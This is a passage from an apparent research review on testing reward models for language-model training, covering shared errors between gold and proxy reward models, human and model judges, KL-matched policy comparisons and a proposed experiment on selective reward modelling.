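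Such overlap is likely because reward models often share base models or training data. For example, the ten leading models that Christian and colleagues studied all inherited some of their values from either Llama or Gemma. In the forecasting experiments by Wang and colleagues, the gold reward came from two models in the same Skywork series, so averaging them cannot cancel errors from shared training data. The problem can also grow over time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that when developers update policies and evaluators together, both can develop the same blind spots.

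Kim and colleagues' mathematics results allow a rare comparison between a gold model and actual correctness. Both standards led to much the same conclusions about which benchmark designs worked best. For the last design in the table, the figures for the two policies were 88% and 84% with the gold model, and 94% and 84% with correctness. This is reassuring for mathematics, but they picked the gold model because it was the best of their reward models at selecting mathematics responses. The same check isn't possible for warmth or tact, which have no correct answers to compare against.

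### Judges from outside the experiment

A language model unrelated to both the gold model and the proxy can expose some of the errors they share, but its reliability as a judge varies. Frick and colleagues gave language models pairs of answers to questions with known solutions, one right and one wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer 86% of the time in mathematics but only 54% in one set of coding problems. Across five subjects, it averaged 68% with one set of judging instructions and 59% with another. A baseline that favours verbose answers was right only 31% of the time on the coding problems, so a judge biased towards length would often be wrong there.

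Some benchmark labels also come from language models. For the factual answers in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues kept only the labels on which two models agreed, then spot-checked the results. A false answer that both models labelled correct could therefore be counted as correct.

People are the most relevant judges of helpfulness, but detecting modest differences takes many votes. Frick and colleagues collected about 2,000 votes per model, which gave 95% confidence intervals of about ±10 points. That was enough to distinguish the best policies from the worst, but not those ranked next to each other. Voters may also miss the same errors as the original raters, so experts with time to look things up, or questions with known answers, are a better test of a policy's factual accuracy.

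### Tests that depend on the policy

A fixed benchmark gives a reward model the same score whatever policy a developer plans to train. Razin and colleagues argue that developers should measure accuracy on the training prompts and the policy's own responses, since those are what the reward model will score. A developer can draw several responses to each prompt, have people or an answer key rank them, and check how often the reward model agrees. Even if the reward model ranks responses accurately, low reward variance can make training slow, so the developer also needs to check the size of the score gaps between responses.

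The evidence is mixed on whether a policy's own responses make a better test. Wen and colleagues compared the original RewardBench answers with test sets drawn from four models. For PPO, the policy's own responses gave the highest correlation with the outcome, 0.65 against 0.61 for RewardBench, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-n, they gave a lower correlation than RewardBench, 0.64 against 0.75. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs that matched a top-ranked response with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards top-ranked responses. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two helped, as Kim and colleagues' second rule suggests, but it raised the PPO correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67.

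Frick and colleagues tested the effect of selection pressure by drawing 32 responses to each prompt from one model and tracking the quality of the reward model's top choice as the number of candidates grew. On one coding benchmark, many reward models picked worse responses when they had more candidates to choose from. Choosing the best of 32 responses produces a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats from the original model, so the test can miss faults that appear only when reinforcement learning moves a policy much further.

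Comparing finished policies can be misleading, because training on one reward model may move the policy further than training on another. Suppose one policy gains 0.5 points of gold reward at a KL divergence of 20 nats from the initial policy, and another gains 0.6 at 60 nats. The second may have been trained on a better reward model, or it may have trained for longer. Researchers can separate these explanations by saving checkpoints and comparing gold rewards at the same KL divergence, provided both policies were trained with the same method.

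Wen and colleagues found KL divergence hard to control, so they used the same training settings for each reward model and calculated

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is the policy trained directly on the gold reward. A value of 0.6 means that training on the proxy achieved 60% of the gain from training on the gold reward with the same settings. This measure requires an extra training run and a gold model, so a developer who has only human labels cannot use it.

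Forecasting from the starting policy's responses takes the least compute of any policy-dependent test. Wang and colleagues used this method to predict changes in formatting and length before training. Their forecasts of rent were accurate only early in training, so a forecast can help a developer discard bad edits but cannot replace the final evaluation.

### A direct test of selective reward modelling

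None of these tests settles whether a reward model of limited capacity should learn every preference difference or concentrate on those that change the policy. An experiment could answer this directly by comparing two reward models that differ only in which pairs they learned from:

1. The researchers choose a starting policy and a base model for both reward models, then set a budget of, say, 20,000 human comparisons for each.
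2. One reward model learns from random pairs in a broad pool. The other learns from pairs chosen because their labels would help decide which of several candidate policies is better. Labels used to find those pairs count towards the budget.
3. A third reward model learns from random pairs of the policy's own responses. If it does as well as the selective one, the benefit comes from recent data rather than from choosing relevant differences.
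4. The researchers train a policy on each reward model with the same prompts and settings, and save checkpoints along the whole run.
5. People who do not know which policy wrote which answer compare the policies at matched KL divergences. Experts check a sample for factual errors, and a separate set of prompts covers rare but serious harms.
6. The researchers repeat the experiment with larger reward models. If limited capacity is the reason to be selective, the advantage should shrink as the models grow.

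Selective modelling would have strong support if human evaluators preferred its policy even though its reward model was no more accurate on the broad pool. If its policy led early but fell behind later, the selected pairs had probably become outdated. If its policy won on ordinary prompts but did worse on rare harms, developers would need to add safety comparisons regardless of how they selected pairs.

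The experiment would take substantial resources but is feasible. An 80% chance of detecting a policy that wins 55% of votes requires about 780 votes. Comparing two policies at six checkpoints in three repeated runs would need about 14,000 votes, slightly more than Frick and colleagues collected. The third reward model, the expert checks and the larger reward models would require further resources.

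Published studies each cover part of this design.

| Study | Equal model size and number of labels | What differed between reward models | Judge of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | Yes | Questions chosen for relevance to the policy, or by other rules | A known reward function, in simulated tasks |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes, against random subsets | Pairs with large score gaps, or random pairs | GPT-4 |
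| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Labels on the same 5,997 pairs | Two gold models, every five steps |
| Frick and colleagues | No | Nine existing reward models | People, after training |

Lindner and colleagues tested the right idea, but not on language models. Of the language-model studies, Wang and colleagues' had the tightest controls, since their edited reward models shared a base model, a random seed and the order of training pairs. But they changed how much the reward models rewarded certain features, not which differences the models had the capacity to learn.

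Lin and colleagues' experiment would need the fewest changes to become a direct test. Researchers would select pairs by their relevance to the policy instead of by score gap, count the labels used for selection, and replace GPT-4 with people who judge the policies throughout training.
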